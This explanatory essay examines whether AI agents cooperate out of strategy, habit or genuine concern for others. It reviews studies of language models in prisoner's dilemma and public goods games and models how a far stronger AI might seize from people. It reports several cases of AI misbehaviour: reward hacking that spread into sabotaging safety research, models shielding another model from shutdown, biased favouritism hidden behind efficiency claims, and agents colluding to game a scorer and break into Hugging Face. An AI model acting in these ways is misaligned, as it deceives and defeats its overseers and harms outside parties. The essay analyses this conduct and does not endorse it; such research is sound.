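Different companies' post-training may also have very different effects. In Hsing and colleagues' team game, before any training on the game, Llama agents cooperated more than 60% of the time and Qwen3-14B agents only about 25%. A model's initial cooperation may not last, since Piche and colleagues' models lost theirs when they were trained to earn points for themselves.

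### From a narrow reward to a broad disposition

A finding about cheating suggests that training can affect much more than the rewarded behavior, so an agent that learns to sell bicycles honestly might also learn something about dividing water between farms. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking, or earning a reward by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. They first taught models about possible tricks, through specially written documents or instructions, and then trained them on coding tasks. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes how the models in this study that discovered such tricks during training went on to misbehave in unrelated settings. Nobody rewarded the models for wider misconduct, yet they sabotaged safety research in 12% of the cases tested.

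This result is the best evidence here that a narrow reward can change a model's character, but narrow rewards don't always have that effect. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The model sometimes found new ways to cheat in unfamiliar tasks but did not become more broadly misaligned. The specially written documents may therefore have contributed to the earlier result.

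MacDiarmid and colleagues also changed the instructions during training so that the model no longer had reason to connect cheating on the task with being bad in general. The model cheated just as often, but the cheating no longer led to other misconduct. What a model learns from a reward may therefore depend on how it interprets the rewarded action.

The same could be true of cooperation. If the dealer's agent learned to disclose faults as part of being an honest seller, the lesson seems more likely to carry over to dividing water between farms than if it learned to disclose them just as a way to get good reviews.

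## Whether models cooperate when defection pays

Cooperation is weak evidence of an agent's motives when the agent benefits from it, so the most informative cases are those where the agent gains nothing by cooperating. In the last round of a game, for example, the partner can no longer reward or punish the agent, and a choice that nobody sees can't affect its reputation. Testing the agent in a new setting can also help show whether its cooperation was only a habit tied to the original one.

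A player's choice in the last round is informative only if the player knows it is the last. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrected its first version on this point. Its models cooperated about 90% of the time through round 15 of a prisoner's dilemma. The first version compared this with the prediction that selfish players will always defect if they know which round is the last. But nobody had told the models when the game would end, so even a selfish player could have had good reason to cooperate.

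*SODE* (2026) describes a comparison in which researchers tell an agent either that future partners will see its choice or that the choice is anonymous and unrecorded. If the agent cooperates less when its choice is anonymous, it was probably protecting its reputation. When the bicycle dealer's agent deals with the emigrating buyer, it is both in its last round and unobserved.

### Twenty-five models in 38 games

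*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including prisoner's dilemmas, auctions and bargaining. Each prompt gave the rules, the record of earlier rounds and the total number of rounds (ten in most games). Affonso labeled the options with neutral letters, such as J and F, so that models would not react to words like "cooperate".

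The models had similar strategic skills, succeeding 62% to 85% of the time in games that reward players for coordinating their choices. Their cooperation in social dilemmas varied far more, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. So in trained models, as well as imagined ones, strategic skill is a poor predictor of cooperation.

| Player | Cooperation overall | In the last round | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
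|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 56.9% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 0% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | Under 2.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| People | About 37% | 10–20% | – | – |

The overall figure for people comes from prisoner's dilemmas played only once, so it is not directly comparable with the models' figures from repeated games. The last-round figure is a better comparison because it comes from repeated games with a known end.

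Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in nearly every first round and in 57% of last rounds. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in 56% and 59% of last rounds. Google's Gemini 3 Pro started at 87% cooperation and stayed above 54% through round nine, then defected in every last round. Its written reasoning also shifted from trust and reputation to strategy and defection. This pattern fits strategic cooperation, and a partner who had seen only the first nine rounds would have had little warning of the final defection.

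The nine most advanced models, including Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only against fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, and only once in each pairing. The fewest cooperation games any model played was 56. With that many games, a rate of 57% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The gap between 57% and zero is far too large to be chance, but small differences between models could be.

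The newest of these models date from early 2026, and developers have since released successors, which may behave differently because cooperation can change sharply between versions. It fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% in Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% in Gemini 3. A dealer who upgrades an honest agent can't assume the new version will be as honest.

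A later study, *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), found a similar split among models of about the same age. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 played 20 rounds against scripted partners. In the last round, the models' behavior ranged from continued cooperation to systematic defection.

### Why a model might cooperate in the last round

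Affonso suggests that cooperation may be a final goal for the Claude models, but acknowledges that they may simply not reason backward from the end of the game. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) found that some models do ignore the end. In a ten-round public goods game, Qwen 2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters did not cut their contributions in the last round, even when the prompt identified it, though they contributed more when the game had no fixed end. Teo concludes that they respond to the general type of game without working out what their place in it implies.

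This explanation is less convincing for more advanced models. Defecting in the last round doesn't require a long chain of backward reasoning, since the player only has to notice that no round follows. De Melo and colleagues also tested their models on a "harmony game", in which cooperating gives the higher payoff whatever the partner does. The newer models cooperated almost every time, so they could evidently identify when cooperation was in their own interest. But a model can do that and still ignore the round number.

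Affonso's other figures suggest how Claude Opus 4.6 might have arrived at 57%. If 59% of its partners had cooperated in round nine, its usual responses would have produced almost exactly this rate:

0.928 × 0.59 + 0.045 × 0.41 ≈ 0.57.

Claude may have treated round ten like any other, returning cooperation and refusing to reward defection. This is plausible because some of the programs it faced defect often.

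Simple altruism would look different. Suppose an agent values its own points plus *w* times its partner's. In the last round, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, its choices are worth:

| | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperates if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner cooperates | 3 + 3*w* | 5 | *w* ≥ 2/3 |
| Partner defects | 5*w* | 1 + *w* | *w* ≥ 1/4 |

A moderately altruistic agent, with *w* at one half, would cooperate with a defector but not with a cooperator, because cooperating with a defector requires a smaller sacrifice and gives the partner a larger gain. Claude did the opposite, behaving more like Gauthier's constrained maximizer, who cooperates even in the last round with anyone she expects to cooperate.

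Claude's last-round cooperation could therefore come from a final goal of treating people fairly or from a habit of reciprocating. Claude mentioned fairness and mutual benefit in its written reasoning through the last round, which fits a final goal, but a model can also learn to write this way as a habit.

### A game with nine strangers

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, tested whether cooperation in one group carries over to another. Groups of ten agents played a public goods game for ten rounds. The pool tripled before the group split it, so each token an agent contributed brought the group three tokens but returned only 0.3 to that agent. Some groups included one or two "anchoring agents", programs that always contributed everything. The other agents ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash or DeepSeek-V3. They could see each member's contribution in some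 groups and only the average in others.

In round 11, each agent played a single game with nine strangers and no anchoring agents. It had ten tokens and no later rounds to consider, and it kept only a summary of its earlier beliefs.

Without anchoring agents, contributions tended to fall over the first ten rounds. One anchoring agent stopped the decline, and two reversed it. But agents that had played with anchoring agents did not give significantly more to strangers than other agents did. Hu and colleagues conclude that most agents returned to self-interest and that the anchoring agents had produced compliance without lasting norms.

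Differences between the models complicate this conclusion. A selfish player would have given the strangers nothing. GPT-4.1 gave very little, but DeepSeek-V3 gave about four tokens out of ten and Gemini-2.5-Flash remained highly generous. Playing with anchoring agents also did not retrain the models, which took only a short summary into the new game. The result shows that a good example has little lasting effect on an agent that mostly forgets it, but it is weaker evidence about an agent whose training has rewarded cooperation many thousands of times.

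Hu and colleagues also report that GPT-4.1 was usually opportunistic, but it gave more than it expected others to give when everyone could see individual contributions and the group had two anchoring agents. They call this a "Chameleon Effect" and interpret it as a strategic mask that hid the model's defection under scrutiny.

But GPT-4.1 gave more to the strangers only after this condition. If it had been cooperating only for an audience, it should have stopped when the audience was gone. The result fits at least as well with the idea that GPT-4.1 learned a norm from a strong public example and kept following it in the next game. So GPT-4.1 evidently responded to being observed, but the experiment doesn't show that it was hiding a wish to defect.

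### Does more reasoning make models selfish?

Some experiments suggest that models cooperate less when they think longer. In Li and Shirado (2025), *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, GPT-4o played a one-shot public goods game with three other players. It cooperated 96% of the time when it answered directly and 33% when it first worked through 15 reasoning steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut cooperation by more than half.

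Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering. Their comparison included the dictator game, in which a player decides how to split money with someone who has no say.

| Model | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Cooperated in public goods game | Average share given in dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 96% | 50% |
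| o1 (reasoning) | 16% | 20% | 42% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 96% | 100% | 47% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking (reasoning) | 3% | 2% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3% | 23% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0% | 0% | 28% |

The reasoning models cooperated much less in the social dilemmas, and groups of them earned less as a result. Over ten rounds of a public goods game, all-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for all-o1 groups.

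Yet the reasoning models gave away more than a quarter of their money in the dictator game, where giving brings no return, so reasoning had not simply made them selfish. Perhaps it led them to treat the dilemmas as problems with a correct answer, which in game theory is to defect. The reasoning steps may also have encouraged defection. In one trial with GPT-4o, the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest".

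These pairs of models may differ in more than how long they reason. Affonso also compared two models with and without extended thinking and found almost no difference in cooperation. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 39% to 40% of the time either way, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5% of the time with extended thinking and 28.5% without. Since models in that study generally wrote out some reasoning before choosing, this suggests that extra thinking makes little difference once a model has done some reasoning.

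*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) gave the games a moral context in a simulation called MoralSim. In one story, two business partners had signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully. In others, rival companies could gain by violating their users' privacy or by selling a cheaper but environmentally harmful cleaning product. The prompts did not give the models a goal.

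The nine models chose the moral option between 7.9% and 76.3% of the time, and none did so consistently. Two reasoning models chose it least often, Qwen-3-235B (7.9%) and DeepSeek-R1 (15.3%). But the reasoning model o3-mini (46.9%) chose it more often than two models that answered without extended reasoning, Gemini-2.5-Flash (30.1%) and DeepSeek-V3 (22.7%).

All nine models cooperated more in the moral stories than in the same games without a story. GPT-4o's cooperation rate rose from 20% to 68%. Most models behaved best toward the business partner and worst when the harm fell on users' privacy. Backmann and colleagues suggest that this may be because the players were partners in the contract story and competitors in the others. If so, an agent could treat the people it works with well while neglecting the interests of everyone else.

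GPT-4o's cooperation also depended heavily on the experiment. It cooperated 95% of the time in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma but only 20% in MoralSim's games without a moral story. In half of those games, its partner always defected.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in four one-shot social dilemmas. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the dilemmas. The five newer models defected almost every time, whether or not they used extended reasoning.

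However, Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximize its own points, so a model that defected was following instructions. The result is therefore little evidence of what the models would do without that instruction. It is more relevant to a dealer who tells an agent to maximize revenue, because it suggests that such an instruction can override whatever cooperative tendencies a model has. One-shot defection can also depend on what a model knows about its partner. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), six of nine models switched to full cooperation once they learned that their partner was sufficiently similar to them.

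Tewolde and colleagues then changed the games so that cooperating could be in a player's own interest. The table shows what share of the possible gain from full cooperation the models achieved.

| Change to the game | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| New partners each round, with records of past play | 23–32% |
| The same partner, with an 80% chance of another round | 59% |
| A mediator who can act for the players | 70% |
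| Contracts with enforceable payments | 80% |

The models mostly justified their choices by their own payoffs, so their cooperation was strategic. Reputation worked worst, although in theory it could have sustained full cooperation. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. This is evidence against the idea that reviews and reputations will make AI agents treat one another well.

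Larger models may be more cooperative than smaller ones from the same developer. In Affonso's study, the small Claude Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and the larger Claude models about 70%. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, far more than GPT-5 Nano and the slightly larger GPT-5 Mini, at 6.3%. Affonso suggests that larger models may have more capacity to represent the cooperative norms in human writing.

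But the small models also played against one another, while the larger ones faced only fixed programs. A model that often meets GPT-5 Nano will have few chances to return cooperation, so part of the gap may come from the difference in opponents. When Teo compared models of different sizes under the same conditions, the larger Qwen models contributed slightly less in the later rounds.

So neither size nor reasoning reliably predicts cooperation. Affonso found that the developer explained more of the variation than either did, which suggests that differences in how companies train their models matter. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), where agents lost nothing by helping others, OpenAI's o3 completed about five times as many tasks when it had more rounds, so some of its apparent unwillingness to help may instead have been poor coordination.

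### A direction that changes the choice

Researchers can also look for the source of cooperation inside a model. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) studied four open models that played 50-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves, with instructions to maximize their own payoff. When the models had to answer with a single word, the three larger ones always cooperated, while Llama-3-8B almost always defected.

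A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers. The model uses the final list to choose its next word. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos read the list after each of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers to see which answer was more likely at that point. "Defect" was more likely for the first three-quarters of the layers. The probability of "Cooperate" then rose to 95% near the end, before the last layer reduced it to 39%. They call this late rise a cooperative override.

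To find what controlled the choice, they recorded the numbers at layer 22 for two contrasting sets of prompts, averaged each set, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, a pattern of increases and decreases across those numbers. They could then add more or less of this pattern while the model ran.

Subtracting a moderate amount of the direction cut the probability of "Cooperate" from 39% to below 1%. Adding a large amount raised it to 97%, though large amounts also garbled the model's text. In a more precise test, setting the direction's strength at a single layer and a single position in the text moved the probability anywhere from 0% to 93%, and the model still wrote fluently.

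The direction did not work the same way in other games. In the stag hunt, each player gets 4 points if both hunt the stag. A player who hunts a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. Adding the supposedly cooperative direction made the model choose the hare more often, which leaves a partner who hunts the stag with nothing. In a game about agreeing on an evening out, moderate steering had no consistent effect. In matching pennies, where one player's gain is the other's loss, it did not reliably control the model's choices.

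Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also repeated the procedure on three new sets of prompts and got three directions that were nearly identical to one another but unrelated to the original direction. Fixing the strength of a new direction never raised the probability of "Cooperate" above 51%.

Changing the wording of the game had a large effect on cooperation:

| Version of the game | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
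|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named "Prisoner's Dilemma" | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No name, same payoffs | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No name, rescaled payoffs | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Actions called "Circle" and "Square" | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |
| Six new dilemmas with neutral words | 0–95% | 7–39% | 4–11% | 0–1% |

The larger models' steady cooperation depended on the words "Cooperate" and "Defect". Tennant and colleagues' trained models had likewise learned to respond partly to the names of the moves. The late rise inside Llama-3-8B also disappeared when the words changed. The rise was present in the version of the model that had only learned to predict text, so it probably comes from human writing rather than later training.

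Cooperation could also have been the selfish choice, so it is misleading to call this an override of self-interest. The models did not know when the game would end, and two players who always cooperate each get 3 points a round, compared with 1 if both always defect. When the larger models played against Llama-3-8B, which defected, they soon defected as well.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also claim that the last layer's correction predicts how models behave when they reason step by step. Their own results contradict this for Llama-3-70B. Its final reading favored "Cooperate" at 82%, but it defected almost every time it reasoned. They describe the model's score of zero as full cooperation, although zero on their scale means mutual defection.

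The steering experiment shows that the direction affects which word Llama-3-8B chooses. But the direction could do this by representing the word "Cooperate", the familiar game or the other player's past moves, without representing anyone's interests. A direction that was part of a prosocial value should favor whichever option helps the other party, whatever the options are called, and its influence should grow with the harm at stake. In the dealer's agent, it should more strongly favor mentioning the crack when the crack could cause a serious accident than when it would only spoil the paint.

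### Recognizing the game or the test

Language models are trained on many texts about the prisoner's dilemma, so they may recall how to play it instead of working out what to do. Llama-3-8B cooperated far more when the game wasn't named, which suggests that its defection depends partly on recognizing the game. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that changing only the size of the payoffs also affects cooperation, even though the strategic problem stays the same. The effect varied by model and prompt language.

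The larger Claude models in Affonso's study cooperated about 70% of the time even when the options were labeled with neutral letters. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), several models continued to cooperate more than people did when the options were called blue and yellow. These models weren't simply responding to the word "cooperate", though they may still have recognized the game from its payoffs.

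A model might also suspect that it is being tested. Numbered rounds, abstract payoffs and an anonymous partner look much more like an experiment than a sale. A strategic agent that noticed this would have a reason to cooperate, because the people running the test might retrain or replace it. But an agent that cared about people might see no reason to cooperate, since a partner that is a fixed program can't be hurt and the points are worth nothing to anyone. Both cooperation and defection in such games are therefore weaker evidence about values than they seem.

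Stories like those in MoralSim make the stakes clearer, but they still describe imaginary people. A better test would give the dealer's agent what looks like an ordinary day's work, with the sale of the cracked frame to the emigrating buyer among many routine ones. Researchers could vary whether anyone could trace the fault and how badly the buyer might be hurt, and check the agent's reasoning for signs that it suspected a test. If the agent disclosed the crack just as often when nobody could trace it, and was more willing to lose the sale when the danger was greater, that would be better evidence of concern for the buyer than any score in a prisoner's dilemma.

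## Whether cooperation holds when AI agents are stronger than people

In most of the games in those experiments, the players were equally able to hurt each other, so a player who cheated usually had something to lose. The emigrating buyer, by contrast, can't retaliate against the bicycle dealer's agent after the sale. If an AI were much more powerful than people, nobody might be able to retaliate against it in any of its dealings.

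### Creatures too weak to resist

In *Of Justice*, a chapter of a book he published in 1751, Hume considered what people would owe to a much weaker species living among us. These creatures could reason, but they would be so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment. Hume thought we would have a duty to treat them gently, but no duties of justice toward them. They could own nothing, because they would have to hand over whatever we wanted, with "our compassion and kindness the only check" on us.

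This follows from Hume's view that rules about property and promises exist because they are useful. He tested the idea by imagining people in different circumstances. If nature supplied everything in abundance, nobody would need rules about property, just as nobody claims to own the air. If a besieged city were starving, its people would ignore those rules to stay alive. The rules would be useless to us in dealing with the powerless creatures because we could take what we wanted without any bad consequences. *Hume on Resentment* points out that the creatures, being rational, could still resent their position, though their resentment wouldn't change anything.

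The same objection comes up in discussions of how to make AI kind. Some researchers want to copy the brain processes that make people care about one another. But those processes may produce stable kindness only in beings that evolved among many others of roughly equal power and still live among them. The saying that power corrupts suggests that human kindness does not always survive a large gain in power. If so, even an accurate copy of a kind person might stop being kind once it was far stronger than everyone else. Researchers could test this in simulations by making one agent steadily more powerful and observing how it treats the others.

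### How strength changes the arithmetic

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how much cooperation can depend on equal strength. Suppose an AI gets 3 points each round by cooperating with people, or 5 points in a single round by seizing what they have. A seizure ends cooperation for good. If the AI then gets 1 point a round, cooperating is worthwhile when the chance of another round is at least 0.5, as in the original game.

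A stronger party loses less from a breakdown, because it can manage alone or keep taking things by force. Let *d* be the AI's payoff in each round after the breakdown, and *p* the chance of another round. Cooperation does at least as well as seizing when

3/(1 − *p*) ≥ 5 + *pd*/(1 − *p*).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *p* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 5*p* + *pd*, and so

*p* ≥ 2/(5 − *d*).

| AI's payoff after a breakdown (*d*) | Required chance of another round | Average length of such a relationship |
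|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 rounds |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3 rounds |
| 2.5 | 0.8 | 5 rounds |
| 2.9 | 0.95 | 21 rounds |
| 3 | 1 | Endless |

When *d* is 3, the AI gains 2 points by seizing and loses nothing afterward, so no probability of another round below certainty is high enough to sustain cooperation. A stronger AI may also be harder to catch. If *d* is 2.5 and people notice only one seizure in ten, the probability needed rises from 0.8 to about 0.98.

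The formula contains only the AI's payoffs, so its result is the same whether people lose a little or everything they have when cooperation breaks down. This is why the objection is so damaging to strategic cooperation. The objection also applies to Gauthier's constrained maximizer, who keeps to arrangements that benefit both sides. Once the stronger side does as well from a breakdown as from cooperation, no arrangement benefits both sides. An agent with a final goal of keeping its promises would still keep old ones, but it would have little reason to make new ones.

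A prosocial value works differently. Suppose again that the AI counts each point that people get as *w* points of its own, and that people get 3 from cooperation and nothing from a seizure. As in the last round of the ordinary game with a cooperative partner, it cooperates if *w* is at least 2/3, even with no future to consider. What it would get after a breakdown doesn't matter. A weaker value can help too, if there may be more rounds. When a breakdown gives the AI 3 points a round and people nothing, it cooperates if

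*p* ≥ 1 − 1.5*w*.

An AI with no concern for people will cooperate only if another round is certain. If it gives their points a fifth of the weight it gives its own, a 0.7 chance of another round is enough.

However, power can increase the temptation as well as remove the penalty. If a seizure were worth 9 points instead of 5, an AI in a single round would have to care about people's points twice as much as its own to hold back. A mild concern for people could therefore restrain an AI for years and then fail once the AI could gain much more. A value that ruled out certain harms would be safer than one that added up everyone's points. Habits don't depend on these sums, but they might not survive overwhelming power, which would be an unfamiliar setting for an agent that had learned to cooperate by selling bicycles.

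### What might still restrain a stronger party

Even a very powerful AI might gain from dealing with people, and Railton thinks people are worth more to it as partners. Hume described how rules of justice spread from families to societies, and then between societies, as people found it useful to deal with one another. Suppose trade raises the AI's payoff from cooperation to 4, while its payoff from a breakdown is 2.5. The chance of another round needed to sustain cooperation then falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

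Economists have long argued that trade can benefit even someone who is better at everything, because nobody has time to do everything. But that argument only compares trading with people to leaving them alone. An AI might gain more by taking the land and electricity that people use. If it could also make its own computer chips, people might have little left to offer it.

Abundance could make seizing less attractive, as in Hume's example of the air. If the AI already had nearly everything it wanted, seizing might bring only 3.2 points, and with a breakdown payoff of 2.5 the required chance would fall to about 0.29. Whether an AI could have nearly everything it wanted depends on its goals. An AI that wanted to protect a forest might soon have enough, but one that wanted to compute as many digits of pi as possible could always use more electricity.

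Among people, institutions restrain strong parties. A large company can't take a customer's bicycle, because the police and courts are stronger than the company. In the example above, a penalty of 1.5 points a round after a seizure would return the AI's breakdown payoff from 2.5 to 1, and the required chance to 0.5. Hume observed that men in many nations reduced women to something like slavery, and had enough force to keep this up as long as they acted together, but he thought women could usually "break the confederacy" by winning men over.

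People might likewise restrain one powerful AI with the help of other AIs. This would work only if the other AIs were strong enough and willing to side with people. If they had more to gain by sharing what the first AI seized, adding more AIs would weaken people's position.

A powerful agent might also hesitate to take control because it can't be sure who else is watching. The opportunity could be a test, or a stronger AI might later judge the agent by how it treated weaker parties. If taking control gained the agent 10 points and being caught by someone stronger lost it 1,000, a 1% chance of being caught would be enough to cancel the gain. But a more capable agent would also be better at finding out whether anyone was watching. And we have no particular reason to assume that the stronger AI would punish mistreatment of people, since it might care about something else.

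These replies give a calculating agent reasons to keep cooperating. Those reasons could hold for a long time, but each depends on circumstances that the agent might eventually change.

A different reply is that people often care about those who can do nothing for them. Many donate to strangers abroad, and many countries have laws against cruelty to animals. Hume noticed that people often extend rules beyond their original purpose. He thought rules of sexual fidelity arose from the need to raise children, yet people also applied them to women past childbearing age. Concern for others may similarly have begun as a way to help relatives and partners and then spread. These examples are good evidence that values can outlast their original use.

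Success in cooperative human settings is weaker evidence that AI agents will protect everyone than that they have some prosocial values. Many people who would never hurt a dog buy meat from pigs that lived in miserable conditions. Hume wrote that Europeans' superiority over the people they called Indians tempted them to throw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". The laws and compassion Europeans had at home did little for the people they conquered. A powerful AI could likewise have a real prosocial value and still treat people badly if that value applied only to others.

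### Whom models treat well

Animals are a useful test of how far a model's concern extends, because they can't reward or punish it. *Would your AI travel agent book a bullfight* gave ten models travel-booking tasks in which some options harmed animals. When the instructions didn't mention animal welfare, nine models scored below 65%, the score expected from choosing at random. But there were only 13 scenarios, and the harmful option was written to fit the traveler's request best, so the models may have just been doing what the traveler asked. Faunalytics' *CompassionBench* reports that almost all models did worse when concern for animals conflicted with cultural or religious practices.

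Models also increasingly deal with other AI systems. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) tested whether models treat one another considerately. The paper defines welfare regard as taking another's possible welfare into account for its own sake, rather than because the other is useful. Nobody knows whether AI models have any welfare, so the study measured only whether models behaved as though they cared about each other's welfare.

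The five models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K3. Each worked in seven realistic settings with another model that it could help, ignore or harm. As a manager, for example, it could comfort a subordinate agent that had received abusive comments about its code. As a coworker, it could give up its place in a queue for shared computers so another agent could make progress. As a researcher, it had to design experiments that might distress the models taking part, but it could add safeguards such as a way for them to leave.

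Averaged across the settings, Claude showed regard for the other model 38% of the time, while the remaining models did so 27% to 32% of the time. The ranking changed a lot between settings. For example, Grok almost never offered comfort but gave up its place in the queue more often than any other model.

Having authority did not make the models less considerate. Claude, Gemini and GPT comforted a subordinate 43% of the time, but supported an equal who was struggling with a proof only 14% of the time. Cassel and colleagues suggest that managing another agent may create a sense of responsibility for it. That would be encouraging if it also applied to people under a powerful AI's control. But a manager also needs its subordinate's work, and may comfort it partly to keep it working. Gemini, for example, told one subordinate that its work that night was "literally saving our release".

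Claude was more considerate when this required less sacrifice. In one test, it reviewed conversations between agents and could step in when an agent was being abusive, but doing so would leave other conversations unreviewed. It always stepped in when fewer than three others would go unreviewed, and did so less often as the number rose toward 200. These results cover only the three conversations, out of six, in which that number affected Claude's choice. Claude was also much more likely to abandon its own task to help an agent that expressed great distress.

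An agent that cared about others would behave roughly this way, since time spent on one conversation might do more good elsewhere. The same pattern is less reassuring if a powerful AI one day has to give something up to leave people alone.

When Cassel and colleagues asked Claude to design experiments on 66 models of different sizes, it raised more concerns about the larger ones. The rank correlation between concern and size was 0.86 (1 would mean that concern always rose with size). When asked to make a false promise to a very small model, Claude reasoned that "lying to a 0.5B parameter model isn't a meaningful ethical issue". This may be sensible, because a tiny network seems less likely to be able to suffer. But an AI that cared less about less sophisticated minds might one day care less about people, if it came to see them as unsophisticated.

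### Favoritism toward one's own kind

Claude and Gemini treated models from their own family better than models from other families, but Grok treated other Grok models worse. Averaged across settings, these differences were up to 13 percentage points.

To find out what caused this, Cassel and colleagues changed the models' names but not the models themselves. In one workplace setting, Claude could share resources with a coworker. It did so 51% of the time when the coworker was GPT-5.5 labeled as Opus 4.8, and 15% of the time when it was Opus 4.8 labeled as GPT-5.5. The coworker's actual model made no significant difference.

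Claude rarely gave the coworker's identity as a reason. It usually said that sharing was most efficient when it shared with coworkers labeled as Claude, and that it had to focus on its own task when it kept the resources from others. Each explanation would have seemed reasonable on its own. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared many cases, so a customer who got a worse deal would have trouble discovering it.

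If buyers send their own agents to bargain with the dealer's agent, a buyer whose agent runs on the same model as the dealer's might get a better price or hear about a fault sooner. The dealer's agent would then be favoring its own group at outsiders' expense, as some human norms do.

The study compared only how models treated different AIs, so it doesn't show that they favor AI over people. Cassel and colleagues cite two relevant experiments, which support different answers. Xie and colleagues (2024) found that most models sent less money to AI partners than to people in trust games. Potter and colleagues (2026) found that all eight advanced models they tested acted on their own initiative to protect another model from shutdown, sometimes by interfering with the shutdown itself. Models may be generous to people in a game about money and still protect another model when people try to shut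 it down.

Cassel and colleagues say they did not establish why the models behaved considerately. A model might be following human etiquette, reacting against anything that resembles harm, or extending its training to be helpful. Because the behavior depended on labels and on how people described the task, they think any concern the models have may be fairly shallow. That would make it closer to a habit tied to certain contexts than to a prosocial value.

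### Agents that helped one another do harm

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to communicate and cooperated on a large scale. The best account of how they treated one another is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent six days working at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. They examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. Because the records were so long, the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI systems. They describe these systems as often unreliable, so the report's counts are approximate.

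Some of the agents' cybersecurity tasks were impossible. Many of the roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages began working together to find a way to make the automated scoring system pass them anyway. About 700 joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and most of them hoped to find information there about how the scoring worked. They often recognized that the intrusion was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely stopped them.

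The agents were generous to one another. They shared discoveries that did nothing for their own scores, and some agents passed on their notes when they were about to finish. METR saw no sign of agents free-riding on others' work. Some volunteered for experiments that could make them fail their own tasks. One noted that it would stop running before it could see the results of its experiment, but that going ahead would be altruistic.

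Other cases look less like generosity. Some agents recruited volunteers and pressured them heavily. One agent still had a large budget for its own task and doubted whether giving it up was worth it. It agreed after others urged it to, reasoning that "our own utility maybe already near zero". Many of the volunteers also believed they had already lost their chance of passing. Some agents put their own tasks first. The agent that first proposed one kind of experiment called off its own attempt minutes before finishing because it judged the risk too high for the likely benefit.

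Such a sacrifice might require little concern for others. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent lowers its own chance of passing by 2 percentage points to raise the chances of 300 others by 0.1 percentage points each. The agent loses 0.02 expected passes, and the others together gain 0.3. The trade would be worthwhile by the agent's own standards if it gave the others' success at least about 7% as much weight as its own.

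Even so, an agent that cared only about its own score would have no reason to make the sacrifice, unless it expected something in return before it stopped running. Strategic cooperation for the agent's own benefit therefore explains these cases poorly. But the agents may have shared a goal of beating the scoring system, and each may have treated its own task as a means to that goal. Cassel and colleagues suggest that the agents might have regarded the whole group as a larger self.

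Tel Aviv University sociology researcher Or Rubin offers three other possible explanations in i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026). The agents may have learned to be so agreeable that they gave in to pressure, they may have absorbed examples of solidarity from human writing, or their training may have rewarded groups for shared success. Only the second explanation has much to do with learning human values, and none has yet been confirmed.

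The investigators classified the reasons of 100 agents that joined the intrusion during its busiest hour. They found that 97 wanted information about the scoring system or access to it, while only 21 expressed a wish to help their peers, strengthen the group or return favors. An agent could have several reasons, and the investigators did not check the classifications closely. Concern for other agents seems to have contributed to the intrusion, but it does not seem to have been the main reason most agents joined.

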